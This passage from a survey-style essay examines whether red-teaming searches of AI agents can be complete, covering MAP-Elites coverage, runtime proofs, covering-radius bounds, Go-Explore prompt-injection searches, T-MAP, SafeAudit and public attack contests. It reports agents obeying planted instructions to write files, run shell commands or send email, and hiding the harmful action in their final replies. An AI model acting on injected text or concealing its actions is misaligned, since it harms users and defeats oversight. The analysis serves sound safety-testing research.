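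The first draw is always new, but when only one trace is still missing, finding it takes another 64 draws on average. Even after 304 draws, there is a 42 percent chance that at least one trace is missing. Enumeration finds them all in 64 runs. Ten actions allow a million traces of length 6, and random sampling needs about 14.4 million draws on average to find every one.

Quality-diversity search can be faster than this if promising traces lead to violations, or slower if it keeps generating traces it has already run. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Mouret, 2018) notes that MAP-Elites needs many evaluations. In a search for attacks on an agent, each evaluation may require several calls to a language model.

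### What a full archive proves

An occupied cell proves that at least one trace fits its description, but gives no information about the other traces that fit. In the toy example, a search can fill all 14 cells in 14 runs. If `rps` occupies {r, s, p}, the archive then has 100 percent coverage and no violations, even though the search has not tried 50 of the 64 traces.

The percentage also depends on the rules for filling cells. *Quality-Diversity Search in Sound Generation* (2026) describes a search that let each new sound fill every cell that was empty or held a worse sound, so coverage was complete from the first sound. When each sound could fill at most one cell, coverage reached only 57 percent. *GoAnt* (2026), which searches for patterns in financial data, counts a cell only if the pattern in it passes a quality threshold set in advance, so poor patterns don't raise coverage.

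Researchers often don't know which cells can be filled, so one of Mouret and Clune's measures ignores any cell that no run of any method filled. This is reasonable for comparing methods, but it means that a fillable cell doesn't lower any method's score if every method missed it.

### What runtime analyses prove

Bossek and Sudholt (2023), in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms*, analyze a simple version of MAP-Elites that searches strings of $n$ bits. The descriptor is the number of ones, so the archive has $n+1$ cells. The search changes a string by flipping each bit independently with a probability proportional to $1/n$. They prove that it fills every cell in an average of order $n^2\log n$ trials, however the strings are scored.

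The main step is short. Take the flip probability to be exactly $1/n$, and suppose the search has a string with $j$ ones and needs one with $j-1$. It chooses the right cell with probability at least $1/(n+1)$. It then flips one of the $j$ ones and nothing else with probability at least $j/(en)$, where $e\approx2.718$. The average wait is therefore at most $en(n+1)/j$. Adding these waits for every $j$, and doubling the total to cover the cells in the other direction, gives at most

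$$2en(n+1)\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n\right)$$

trials. For $n=99$ this is about 279,000. There are $6\times10^{29}$ strings of that length, so the search can fill all 100 cells after trying almost none of them.

Fewer, wider cells can take much longer to fill. Suppose the tester groups the same strings into ten cells, for 0 to 9 ones, 10 to 19 ones and so on, and scores each string by its number of ones. The second cell soon holds a string with 19 ones, the highest score possible there. The search then has to flip at least ten of those ones at once to reach the first cell from that string, which takes on the order of $10^{16}$ trials. Strings with fewer ones in the second cell would make the step easy, but the search discards them because they score lower.

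Bossek and Sudholt also distinguish between filling a cell with any string and finding the best string for it. If only one string in a large cell has a high score and the others give no clue to which one it is, finding it can take exponential time. A tester faces the same difficulty if one violating trace shares a cell with a huge number of harmless ones.

Other analyses prove stronger results by choosing a descriptor that suits the problem. *Theoretical Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms for a Classical Path Planning Problem* (2024) studies a search that can also combine two stored paths. On average, the search finds the best path for every cell within order $n^{3.25}(\log n)^{1/4}$ trials. Shortest paths suit this method because any stretch of a shortest path is itself a shortest path, so the intermediate steps always score well.

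*Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) considers the problem of covering $m$ items with the collection of sets that has the lowest total weight. MAP-Elites, using the number of items covered as the descriptor, efficiently finds a solution whose total weight is at most $\ln m+1$ times the minimum. No efficient method can do much better unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

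These proofs don't carry over to agents. Testers don't know the probability that a reworded prompt will move a trace to a neighbouring cell, and half of an attack may score no better than a harmless trace. The proofs also bound the average time, so a search that has run that long may still have empty cells.

### A guarantee based on distance

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) examines what a tester can conclude from archive coverage. It tests process reward models, which score each step of a written solution. Developers use these scores to rank solutions and train other models. Shihab and Afrin look for edits that make a correct solution wrong but raise its score, and they measure an edit's severity by the size of the increase. Their archive has 25 cells, one for each combination of five edit types and five strengths.

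After a search, a developer might retrain the model on the harmful edits and claim that it is now robust. The paper separates three numbers that a developer making this claim might confuse: the number of cells the search visited, the number in which it found a harmful edit, and the number for which the tester has a proven upper limit on severity after retraining. A guarantee requires the upper limits, which search alone can't supply, because the worst edit it finds in a cell shows only that the true worst is at least that bad.

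If a tester has an upper limit of $\varepsilon$ on severity for a fraction $\rho$ of the cells, then at most a fraction $1-\rho$ can have a severity above $\varepsilon$. This helps limit the average severity, but not the worst. For example, if every cell starts equally severe and a repair brings all but one to zero, the worst severity hasn't changed.

Shihab and Afrin demonstrate this on an artificial grid of 576 cells with known severities, the highest set to 1. At each stage, they reduced the severity of every cell in the archive to 0.017 and recorded the highest remaining severity. The last column below, added for comparison, gives the coverage expected from drawing cells uniformly at random.

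| Trials | Cells covered by MAP-Elites | Worst remaining severity | Expected coverage from random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 29% | 1.00 | 29% |
| 500 | 55% | 0.95 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 82% | 0.95 | 82% |
| 2,000 | 96% | 0.62 | 97% |
| 4,000 | 99.8% | 0.15 | 99.9% |
| 8,000 | 100% | 0.02 | 100% |

At 96 percent coverage, the average severity is at most about 0.04, but the worst cell is still at 0.62, and an attacker can choose that cell. MAP-Elites also covered the grid no faster than random draws would have. Checking each cell once would have taken 576 trials.

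#### The covering radius

To limit the worst case, the paper adds a metric, a measure $d$ of the distance between any two edits. Let $B$ be the finite set of edits the tester has checked. Its covering radius $r(B)$ is the greatest distance from any possible edit to the nearest checked one. The paper also assumes that severity is Lipschitz, meaning that for some constant $L$, the severities of two edits differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. If every checked edit has severity at most $\varepsilon$ after the repair, then every possible edit has severity at most

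$$\varepsilon + L\,r(B).$$

This holds because every edit lies within $r(B)$ of some checked edit with severity at most $\varepsilon$, and moving from the checked edit to the other can increase severity by at most $L\,r(B)$.

#### Results on real models

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open model from Alibaba, and solutions to school maths problems. When a solution's score was the average of its step scores, the search found 44 harmful edits, spread over 10 of the 25 cells. The largest increase in score was 0.294 on a scale from 0 to 1. The main weakness was to padding, which raises the average when the added steps score higher than the existing ones. For example, if four steps average 0.7 and someone adds four that average 0.9, the overall average rises to 0.8. When a solution's score was its lowest step score, padding couldn't raise it, and the search found only one harmful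 edit.

A second model, from the RLHFlow project, had harmful edits in all 25 cells, but none raised its score by more than 0.005. By coverage, it looks far more vulnerable than the Qwen model, although its worst case was roughly fifty times milder. On a third model, the software that read the scores failed and returned only zeros. Shihab and Afrin excluded that run, which would otherwise have looked like perfect robustness.

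They also compared search methods, allowing 45 trials per problem. Exhaustive enumeration of the grid found harmful edits in 48 percent of the cells, MAP-Elites in 40 percent, and a search for the single worst edit in 12 percent. With only 25 cells to check, heuristic search had no advantage.

Retraining the Qwen model on the harmful edits helped. On 54 problems not used for retraining, the number with a harmful edit fell from 8 to between 2 and 4, and the largest increase fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. But harmful edits from random or exhaustive search worked at least as well as those from the MAP-Elites archive.

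Finally, Shihab and Afrin put measured values into the distance formula. They used 0.46 for $L$, the largest ratio they had observed, and assumed that repair would leave a severity of 0.02. Checking 5, 10, 15 or 20 cells left the covering radius at 1, so the limit was 0.48, higher than any increase they had seen on this model. The radius fell to zero, and the limit to 0.02, only when they checked all 25 cells. They don't claim either limit as a guarantee. Among other problems, the true $L$ could exceed 0.46, and they measured distances between cells even though two edits in the same cell can differ substantially.

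### Whether the guarantee can work for tool traces

The smoothness assumption is at least reasonable for average step scores. If the other scores stay the same, adding one step to a solution with $k$ steps can change the average by at most $1/(k+1)$. The theorem also considers only edits that make the answer wrong, which avoids the jump between a right answer and a wrong one. The equivalent for tool traces would be to consider only violating traces, but those are what the tester is trying to find.

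The natural measure of severity for a tool trace is the predicate's verdict, 0 or 1, and a single argument can change it. For example, a trace that sends a confidential report to the user's manager may be allowed, but changing only the address to a stranger's makes it a violation.

Let $\delta$ be the smallest distance between a safe trace and a violating one. The verdicts on two traces that far apart can differ by 1, so $L$ must be at least $1/\delta$. If every checked trace is safe, the formula therefore gives a limit of at least $r(B)/\delta$. The limit rules out a violation only if it is below 1, so the covering radius $r(B)$ must be smaller than $\delta$.

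If the distance between two of the toy agent's traces is the number of positions at which their actions differ, then $\delta=1$, because `rsp` breaks the rule and `rsw` doesn't. The covering radius is a whole number, so it has to be zero, which means checking all 64 traces. The guarantee then requires as many checks as exhaustive enumeration and proves the same thing.

Estimating $L$ from examples is risky. The 64 traces form 288 pairs that differ in exactly one action, and the verdict changes in only 18 of them. A tester who examined ten of these pairs at random would have a 52 percent chance of seeing no change. They might then estimate $L$ as zero and conclude that checking one safe trace was enough.

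A graded score can still jump. If severity is measured as the amount of secret data that reaches an unauthorised recipient, changing one address can raise the score from zero to the size of a whole file.

The tester could instead set the distance between equivalent traces to zero, but this amounts to merging equal states and needs the same proof.

Smoothness is more plausible for the model's choices than for the tools. If the agent samples its output, the probability that it makes a particular call may change gradually as an attacker rewords a message. To use the theorem, a tester would need an upper limit on how quickly that probability can change, but measured examples show only that the maximum rate is at least as high as the fastest change observed. A limit on the model's behaviour also wouldn't cover a filter or permission check that treats two similar arguments differently.

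## Experiments with exact and heuristic search

The simplest way to measure what a heuristic search misses is to enumerate a small problem completely and count how much of the resulting list the heuristic search also found. Two studies from 2026 made roughly this comparison, but both tested ordinary programs, not AI agents.

### Attacks that need two edits

In programming by example, a user gives a few inputs with the right outputs, and software infers a program that turns those inputs into those outputs. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (Si and Zhang, 2026) studies an attacker who can change some of the examples. Suppose a user wants a program that takes the first word, and shows that "Ada Lovelace" should become "Ada" and "Grace Hopper" should become "Grace". If the attacker changes the second output to "Hopper", then "take the first word" and "take the second word" each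 fit one example, and the software may choose the wrong one.

The number of edits an attack needs depends on the margin, which is the number of examples on which the intended program and a rival give different outputs. At a margin of $\mu$, an attacker who changes $k$ of those outputs to match the rival leaves the rival with $\mu-k$ mistakes and the intended program with $k$. The software picks the program with fewer mistakes, so the attack works if

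$$\mu-k<k.$$

One edit is therefore enough when the margin is 1, and two are enough when it is 2 or 3. If the two programs make the same number of mistakes, the simpler one wins, and a fixed order breaks any remaining tie.

Si and Zhang generated 30 tasks at each margin and ran three searches for harmful edits. Exact search tried every combination of replacement outputs from a fixed pool. Greedy search chose edits one at a time, looking only one step ahead. Beam search kept the 32 most damaging partial attacks after each step and extended all of them.

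| Margin | Edits allowed | Candidates | Exact search | Greedy search | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 15 | all 30 tasks | all 30 | all 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 18 | none | none | none |
| 2 | 2 | 153 | all 30 | none | all 30 |
| 3 | 1 | 21 | none | none | none |
| 3 | 2 | 210 | all 30 | none | all 30 |

Greedy search missed every attack that needed two edits. The first edit does no visible damage by itself, so greedy search has no basis for choosing the right one. Si and Zhang warn that a tester who reports only greedy attacks can wrongly conclude that a task is robust.

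The success of beam search is weak evidence for the heuristic, because on these tasks the search was an exhaustive enumeration. The tasks at margin 2 have six examples, and the counts are consistent with three replacement outputs for each, which gives 18 single edits and 135 pairs, or 153 in all. A beam of width 32 keeps all 18 single edits after the first step, so it tries every pair in the second. The same is true at margin 3, with 21 single edits. The tasks were too small to test how often beam search misses attacks when it has to discard some partial ones.

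Exact search was exact only for the candidates in its pool. On a set of public benchmark tasks, searching a pool of 20 candidates missed a flaw that searching a pool of 100 found. The limit on edits mattered even more. With five examples per task and two replacement outputs for each, the search for attacks of up to two edits found nothing in any of 66 tasks. With three edits allowed, it found a successful attack on all 66. A tester who stopped at two edits would have completed the enumeration without finding any of these vulnerabilities.

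### Two rare bugs and the order of checking

Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, examined 6,988 programs that AI systems had written for graphics processors. Each was meant to compute the same array of numbers as a slower reference program, and each had passed a test on random inputs. Their tool, Dirigo, takes one position in the output array and uses a constraint solver to check whether the two programs agree there for every possible input. Agreement at every position proves that the programs are equivalent except for rounding errors, which Dirigo ignores by treating computer arithmetic as exact.

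The tool found bugs in 600 of the programs. It caught 374 of these earlier, while working out what each program computes, and the other 226 by checking positions. Of those 226, 218 showed up at the first position checked, so the order of checking hardly mattered.

The order in which positions are checked mattered a great deal for rare bugs. Dirigo's heuristic order starts with positions where bugs in this kind of code are likely, such as those written by the first and last threads. It then tries at least one position for each branch of the code, then the ends of the array, then random positions. Biberstein and colleagues compared this with sequential order, which goes through the array from the beginning. The last column, added for comparison, gives the average wait if each check picked a position at random.

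| Positions showing the bug | Heuristic order | Sequential order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | found after 32 checks | not found after 668 | about 330 |
| 0.1% | found after 1,289 checks | not found after 9,083 | about 1,000 |

The heuristic order was about ten times as fast as random checking on the first bug. It was no faster on the second, perhaps because it had already used up its preferred positions and was checking at random. Sequential order did far worse than random. If 0.1 percent of positions show a bug and they are scattered at random, the chance of missing all of them in 9,083 checks is about 1 in 9,000. Presumably the faulty positions were clustered, and the sequential search spent thousands of checks on positions that ran through the same correct code.

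Biberstein and colleagues finished enumerating 1,646 programs and proved them correct at every position, which no heuristic order could have done with fewer checks. They projected that enumeration would take less than an hour on 40 threads for 58 percent of the programs with no known bug, but seven years for the slowest.

An unfinished enumeration can do worse than a heuristic search, or even than picking at random. Two bugs are a small sample, but the toy agent from earlier shows how this can happen. Suppose the tester starts a fourth round in the order `r`, `s`, `w`, `p` and stops halfway. The search has then covered all 128 traces that begin with `r` or `s` and none of the 128 that begin with `w` or `p`. Shuffling the traces within the round removes this bias and keeps the completeness proof valid, since the induction doesn't depend on their order.

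Dirigo's list is also less complete because it reports a difference at a position only if it can produce an input on which the real programs behave visibly differently. In another 221 cases, the solver found a difference that Dirigo could not confirm. Some of these may come from errors in Dirigo's model of the code, and some may be real bugs that are missing from the list.

### The missing comparison on agents

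Neither study involves an agent that calls tools. Si and Zhang gave 20 of their tasks to language models, which had to infer the pattern from examples in a prompt. With one example changed, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 20 correct answers to none. So attacks found by searching a simple program can carry over to a language model, but the models only answered single questions and did not carry out a sequence of actions.

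The agent studies below compare heuristic searches with one another or with simple prompting. None of them enumerates all of an agent's traces and then checks how many of the violations a heuristic search finds. The closest earlier result is from Shihab and Afrin, who found harmful edits in more cells of a 25-cell grid by enumerating it than by using MAP-Elites, but their target was a model that scores maths solutions, not an agent.

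A small version of the experiment would be feasible. Ten fixed messages, with up to three per conversation, give 1,110 traces. Replaying each trace 59 times is enough to catch a violation that occurs in 5 percent of runs with 95 percent confidence. At five seconds per run, the enumeration would take less than four days. The result would cover only those ten messages, but the tester would know approximately how many traces produce violations and could run a heuristic search on the same messages to see what share of them it found.

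### Go-Explore on GPT-4o-mini

When the total number of vulnerabilities is unknown, the best evidence about a heuristic search is how much its results vary between runs. Bhatt and colleagues provide some of this evidence in a study that used Go-Explore to look for prompt injections in a GPT-4o-mini agent. The agent had tools for files, email, web pages, web requests and shell commands, and some of the files contained planted instructions. The main experiments consisted of 28 runs lasting 20 to 180 seconds.

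Ten of these runs tested two state signatures with five random seeds each. The seed, which sets the program's random choices, affected which stored traces the search returned to and how it changed them. One signature recorded only tool names, while the other also recorded arguments, outputs and the user's messages. The table shows the number of findings, meaning traces on which a predicate fired.

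| Signature | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Seed 789 | Seed 1337 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names only | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Full | 16 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 4.6 |

The full signature is more than twice as productive on average, but only because of seed 42. Without that seed, both signatures average 1.75. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that the choice of seed matters more than the choice of signature, and that comparisons based on one seed are unreliable.

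Most of their other experiments used only seed 42. In one, they gave the search bonus points for traces that looked like real attacks, and the findings fell from 16 to 1. This may be a real effect, since the agent also made far fewer tool calls, 7 instead of 84. But the 16 is the same unusually high result as in the table. With any of the other four seeds, the starting figure would have been between 0 and 4, and a result of 1 would have meant little.

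The seed may not be the main source of the variation. In another experiment, three agents with the same settings and the same seed ran for 60 seconds each and produced 7, 0 and 0 findings. GPT-4o-mini ran at temperature 0.7, so its replies differed between runs even with the same seed. To separate the effect of the seed from the randomness in the model's replies, a tester would have to run each seed several times.

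#### Clean results from runs in which nothing happened

At least four of the 28 runs, including one that lasted 180 seconds, ended without any tool calls. Each has zero findings, the same result as a run in which the agent made hundreds of tool calls and never broke a rule, but a predicate that checks tool calls had none to check. Any report of a search with no findings should therefore include the number of tool calls the agent made.

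The opposite problem was the high rate of false alarms mentioned earlier. The run with the most bonus-driven activity had 18 findings and no verified attacks. A single agent that combined several of the team's improvements had 26 findings, of which 5 were verified, all of one type. A group of three simpler agents with different strategies had 16 findings, of which 2 were verified, each of a different type. A tester who wants a complete list of vectors would prefer the group's result, although it had fewer findings and fewer verified attacks.

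The choice of signature is harder to judge. Bhatt and colleagues recommend the simple tool-names signature, having found six verified attacks with it and none with finer signatures. But the comparison isn't fair, because all six attacks came from a longer run with a guardrail (a filter that blocks suspicious text), while the run with the full signature and no verified attacks lasted 90 seconds and had no guardrail. A finer signature may still fix the problem described earlier, where 96 percent of an attacker's requests fell into one cell.

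#### A plateau at four types, and another at one

In a separate test of scale, Bhatt and colleagues ran up to 100 agents for 60 seconds each, with different seeds. Without a guardrail, about 20 agents found four types of attack. Adding more agents raised the total number of attacks to 54 but revealed no new types, so the paper recommends using about 20 agents to discover them.

With the guardrail on, the agents found just one type of vulnerability, in which an agent writes what planted text tells it to. Increasing the number of agents to 100 didn't change this. Bhatt and colleagues explain that the guardrail blocked the other types.

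Yet the longer guarded run mentioned above found three types: two attacks of the writing type, two that ran shell commands and two that the paper labels remote code execution. One table in the paper lists this run as 150 seconds long with 10 findings, and another lists it as 90 seconds long with 12. On either figure, the 100 short runs together had at least 40 times as much search time but found fewer types. A tester who stopped after those runs and looked at the flat curve would probably have declared the list complete with one type.

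Bhatt and colleagues don't discuss this discrepancy or claim that a plateau is no proof of completeness. That conclusion is an inference from their figures, and it rests largely on one run that nobody has repeated. A simple calculation also supports it. If each 60-second agent has a 1 percent chance of finding some further type, the 80 agents added in going from 20 to 100 will all miss it 45 percent of the time. If reaching the type takes longer than 60 seconds, no number of 60-second agents will find it.

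The plateau at four may also have been incomplete, again depending on how attack types are counted. Across its experiments, the paper names attacks that run shell commands, execute code remotely, write files, send email and read secrets. If these are five separate types, the 100 unguarded agents missed at least one. But elsewhere the paper counts sending email as a form of writing, which would make four types.

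These results come from one small model from 2024. The paper mentions that gpt-oss-20b, a model with less safety training, yielded between 132 and 144 attacks, but excludes those results from the study. The counts are therefore a poor guide to current agents. The variation between runs is more likely to apply to them, since most deployed agents also sample their output.

### What coverage means in three archives

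Three studies from 2026 show how differently archive coverage can behave from one search to another.

*T-MAP* tests agents connected to tool servers for running code, using Slack and Gmail, browsing the web and managing files. Its archive has 64 cells, one for each pair of eight risk categories and eight attack styles. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) tests chat models with single messages and no tools. Its archive is a 25-by-25 grid that sorts prompts by how indirect the request is and how much authority the writer claims. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) also tests chat models, most of them released in 2024 or early 2025. Its archive has 216 cells for combinations of strategy, text encoding and prompt length.

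| Study | Model | Cells | Prompts | Cells filled | Cells with a successful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T-MAP* | GPT-5-mini, with tools | 64 | 300 per environment | 100% | 58% |
| Munshi and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 625 | 15,000 | 63% | 59% |
| Munshi and colleagues | GPT-OSS-20B | 625 | 15,000 | 36% | 23% |
| Munshi and colleagues | GPT-5-Mini | 625 | 15,000 | 72% | 0% |
| Mitra | four chat models | 216 | up to 900 per model | 17% | not given |

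T-MAP writes a starting prompt for every cell, so its archive is full before the search begins, and only the last column is informative. In the grid that Munshi and colleagues used, a language model decides which cell a prompt belongs to, so a cell can stay empty. Their search reached its highest coverage on the model for which it found no harmful replies. Coverage measured how easily the search could move around the grid and had no clear relation to how vulnerable the model was.

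#### A plateau that another method passed

The results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, are the clearest evidence that a search can plateau before it has found all of a target's vulnerabilities. MAP-Elites levelled off early and ended with 227 cells filled. PAIR, an older method in which one language model repeatedly refines a prompt aimed at another, filled 395 cells with the same budget of 15,000 queries. MAP-Elites therefore missed at least 168 cells that could be filled.

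PAIR found harmful replies in 73 cells, and MAP-Elites found them in 146. Munshi and colleagues report only these totals, so it's unclear how many of PAIR's 73 cells MAP-Elites missed. If it missed even one, neither method's list was complete.

In Mitra's experiments, the number of filled cells stopped rising around generation 20 of 30, at 36 of 216. Mitra interprets this as convergence and considers the budget sufficient for a space of this size. That could be right, because if strategy and encoding largely fix a prompt's length, most of the cells can never be filled and 36 may be close to the maximum. But the curve would look the same if the search had run out of ways to change its prompts. With 30 candidates per generation and no second method for comparison, the two explanations are hard to distinguish.

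Coverage can also vary a lot between repeated runs. Munshi and colleagues tested five more models with 3,000 queries and three runs each. For Llama 4 Maverick, coverage averaged 24 percent with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, whereas for Claude Haiku 4.5 the deviation was less than one point. One run is therefore not enough to tell whether a coverage figure is precise or nearly meaningless.

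#### The same model with and without tools

GPT-5-mini appears in two of the studies. Munshi and colleagues tested it as a chat model and got no reply above the harm threshold in 15,000 queries, and the three other methods they tried did no better. In the T-MAP experiments, where it acted as an agent with tools, it completed a harmful task in 58 percent of the cells after only 300 prompts in each environment.

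The studies used different prompts, harm categories and judges, so the gap doesn't measure what tools add. One should still expect such a gap, because giving the model tools changes the action set, the environment and the predicate.

#### Cells and tool sequences

T-MAP is also the only one of the three studies that counts routes as well as cells. It compares its method with four simpler ones, each using 300 prompts per environment. An attack counts as realised only if the agent completes the harmful task through its tools. The figures are averages over the five environments.

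| Method | Cells with a realised attack | Distinct successful tool sequences |
|---|---|---|
| One new prompt per cell | 1.9% | 1.2 |
| Repeated new prompts | 10.0% | 6.0 |
| Refining each cell's own prompt | 15.6% | 9.2 |
| Standard evolution | 32.5% | 12.8 |
| T-MAP | 57.8% | 21.8 |

T-MAP realised attacks in 37 cells on average, but these attacks used only about 22 distinct tool sequences. Several cells must therefore have held the same sequence in a different style, which is the repetition the paper warned about.

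Standard evolution copies a successful prompt into another cell and rewrites it, much as Rainbow Teaming does. In the table, it found about 13 sequences, while a better search found 22 with the same number of prompts. A tester who had used only standard evolution would have had no sign that there were more to find, and there is no reason to think that 22 is the total either.

Much of the improvement comes from a record of which tool calls have worked. For each pair of consecutive tools, T-MAP stores how often the second call succeeded after the first, how often it failed, and why. The model that writes new prompts uses this record to avoid sequences that tend to fail. Without the record, the share of realised attacks fell from 58 to 46 percent, and the share of attempts that ended in a tool error rose from 11 to 20 percent.

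This resembles skipping calls that the environment would reject, but past failures don't prove that the skipped calls can never contribute to an attack. A pair of tools may have failed twice because of a badly formed argument and still be part of a working attack. Avoiding the pair is sensible when the goal is to find as much as possible in 300 prompts, but it leaves a gap in any claim of completeness because attacks that use the pair go unchecked.

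The budget is also small for ruling anything out. With 300 prompts over 64 cells, the average is fewer than five per cell, so the 42 percent of cells without a realised attack reflect only about five failed attempts per cell.

### SafeAudit and the gaps in existing benchmarks

Chen and colleagues test the completeness of existing benchmarks by looking for unsafe behaviour that the benchmarks leave out. In their system, SafeAudit, a language model writes new test cases. They call this part an enumerator, but it doesn't enumerate in the sense used so far, because the model can leave cases out.

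The model first generates abstract patterns of tool calls and ways each pattern could go wrong. For example, a search might return two matching contacts and the agent might pick one without asking the user. The model then turns each pattern into complete test cases, varying the user's job, the business setting and how much the user leaves to the agent. The users in these cases mean no harm, so the dangers differ from those of prompt injection.

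SafeAudit produced 500 cases for each environment, 20 for each of 25 patterns. Ten tools allow 1,110 different sequences of up to three calls, so 25 patterns are only a sample, even if they are well chosen.

#### How rule-resistance works

Chen and colleagues' test for whether a case is new, mentioned earlier, is what they call rule-resistance. They apply it in four steps:

1. For every case in the benchmark, a language model writes a safety rule specific enough to prevent the unsafe behaviour in that case when added to the agent's instructions.
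2. A program selects a small set of rules that together cover the benchmark's cases, and people remove the ones that repeat each other.
3. The agent runs the newly generated cases with the first rule in its instructions. Cases that a judge model now considers safe drop out.
4. The researchers add the next rule and run the remaining cases again, and so on until they have used every rule.

The share of generated cases that are still unsafe at the end is the uncovered rate.

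The earlier figure of more than 20 percent comes from three benchmarks, with four environments from each. Individual rates vary widely around it. The table averages the rates over the four environments from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | 60% | 59% | 20% |
| AgentHarm | 16% | 8% | 15% |
| ToolSafety | 60% | 22% | 22% |

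The average over all 36 combinations of environment and model is 31 percent, but 17 of the 36 are below 20 percent, including all 12 for AgentHarm. Results varied among five newer models. On five Agent-SafetyBench environments, GPT-5's rates were between 7 and 13 percent, and Qwen3-32B's were between 28 and 46 percent.

#### What the uncovered rate measures

The variation between models suggests that the uncovered rate depends partly on the model being tested. Agent-SafetyBench contains the same cases for every model, yet its uncovered rate is three times as high with GPT-4o-mini as with Llama 3.1 8B. A case can stay unsafe because no rule addresses it, or because the agent fails to follow a rule that does. Chen and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low rates partly to its ability to apply the rules to new situations.

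Their second measure suggests that the overlap is substantial. They described each remaining unsafe case by what went wrong, at which step, and in what scenario, then checked whether the benchmark already had a similar case. In most environments, it had none for more than half of the remaining cases. The others remained unsafe under the rules even though the benchmark already contained similar cases.

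Repetition can also raise the rate. If the model writes the same flaw 20 times in different words, all 20 count unless a rule prevents it. The rate is a share of the test cases that SafeAudit wrote, so it does not measure the share of all unsafe behaviours that the benchmark misses.

The procedure also lowers the rate because each added rule requires another run, and a single safe verdict permanently removes a case. If an agent's behaviour varies between runs, a case that ends badly 90 percent of the time has only a 35 percent chance of surviving ten runs, even if none of the ten rules affects it. A case is also removed if the judge mistakenly calls a run safe. The main judge model is 91.5 percent accurate, and replacing it with GPT-4.1 changed one environment's rate from 56 to 46 percent and another's from 38 to 44 percent.

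The basic finding holds despite these problems. With GPT-4o-mini on Agent-SafetyBench and ToolSafety, more than 40 percent of the new cases in every environment ended badly even after the agent had received all the rules drawn from the benchmark, far more than judge error could explain.

SafeAudit's list is also incomplete. In 5 of the 36 combinations, a competing generator that starts from risk categories had a higher uncovered rate with the same number of cases. The largest gap was in ToolSafety's utility environment with Llama 3.1 8B, where the competing generator's rate was 50 percent and SafeAudit's was 35 percent.

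Instead of claiming completeness, Chen and colleagues plot the uncovered rate for 10 to 100 cases in two environments. The rate rises and then levels off, which they take as progress towards broader coverage of the unsafe cases. But if the rate is the share of cases tested so far that are unsafe, as its definition implies, then a curve that settles at 50 percent means that every further hundred cases still adds about 50 unsafe ones. Seeing whether discoveries are running out would require plotting the number of distinct patterns, as Bhatt and colleagues did with attack types, and even that curve can flatten before all the patterns have been found.

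The paper disclaims absolute completeness. It also notes that SafeAudit writes its cases without learning from earlier results, and proposes a version that would focus on the kinds of pattern that have produced the most failures. This version would probably find more failures in the same number of cases, but it would also make SafeAudit a heuristic search, which can neglect patterns that produced no failures early on.

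## Attack contests and statistical estimates of what was missed

An automated search can try only the attacks that its language model writes. A public contest instead recruits people, lets them use any method and pays them for successful attacks. Gray Swan has hosted two large such contests for AI agents. The results are observational, because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack and nobody divided the search space among them.

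### Two public contests

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which participants attacked agents built on 22 models from eight developers. Each scenario specified an agent, its simulated tools, a harmful goal and the criteria for success. The organisers hid the models' names and released new scenarios in four weekly waves. Participants could write to the agent directly or plant instructions in material it would read. An AI system gave the first verdict on each attack, and participants could appeal to human experts.

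*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports the later contest, which NIST also described. The contest covered 18 scenarios with ordinary tools, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operate a screen. The participant controlled one fixed piece of text, such as an email, and the agent had a single turn to respond. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's final reply concealed it.

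| | 2025 contest | Contest reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | three weeks |
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 60,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Participants broke every model in both contests. In the 2025 contest, they did so for every type of harmful behaviour tested. Planted instructions worked in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for direct messages.

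In the later contest, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, including those that participants never submitted for judging. The conditions also favored attackers, who could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Even at 0.5 percent, an attacker who made 139 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

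### Attacks that transfer between models

After the later contest, the organisers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks in this set that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus and worked 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they worked 25 to 64 percent of the time on more vulnerable models.

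Zou and colleagues had found the same asymmetry in 2025, as well as shared weaknesses among models from the same developer. One attack template, reusable by changing only the harmful request, worked in 58 percent of scenarios on one Gemini model and 33 percent on models from Cohere and Meta. They also built a benchmark of 4,700 attacks from the contest. With ten attacks per scenario, most models, including some that had not been in the contest, failed in nearly all scenarios.

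Some of this transfer may have occurred because participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next. The collection therefore probably contains more attacks that work across models than independent searches would have produced.

Transfer also shows that a model's contest record can be incomplete. About 67 of the 2,679 attacks worked on Opus in the rerun, but only 44 of the 2,679 had come from successes against Opus. So at least 20 attacks that had succeeded against other models also worked on Opus. The contest had missed these unless participants had already used the same texts on Opus.

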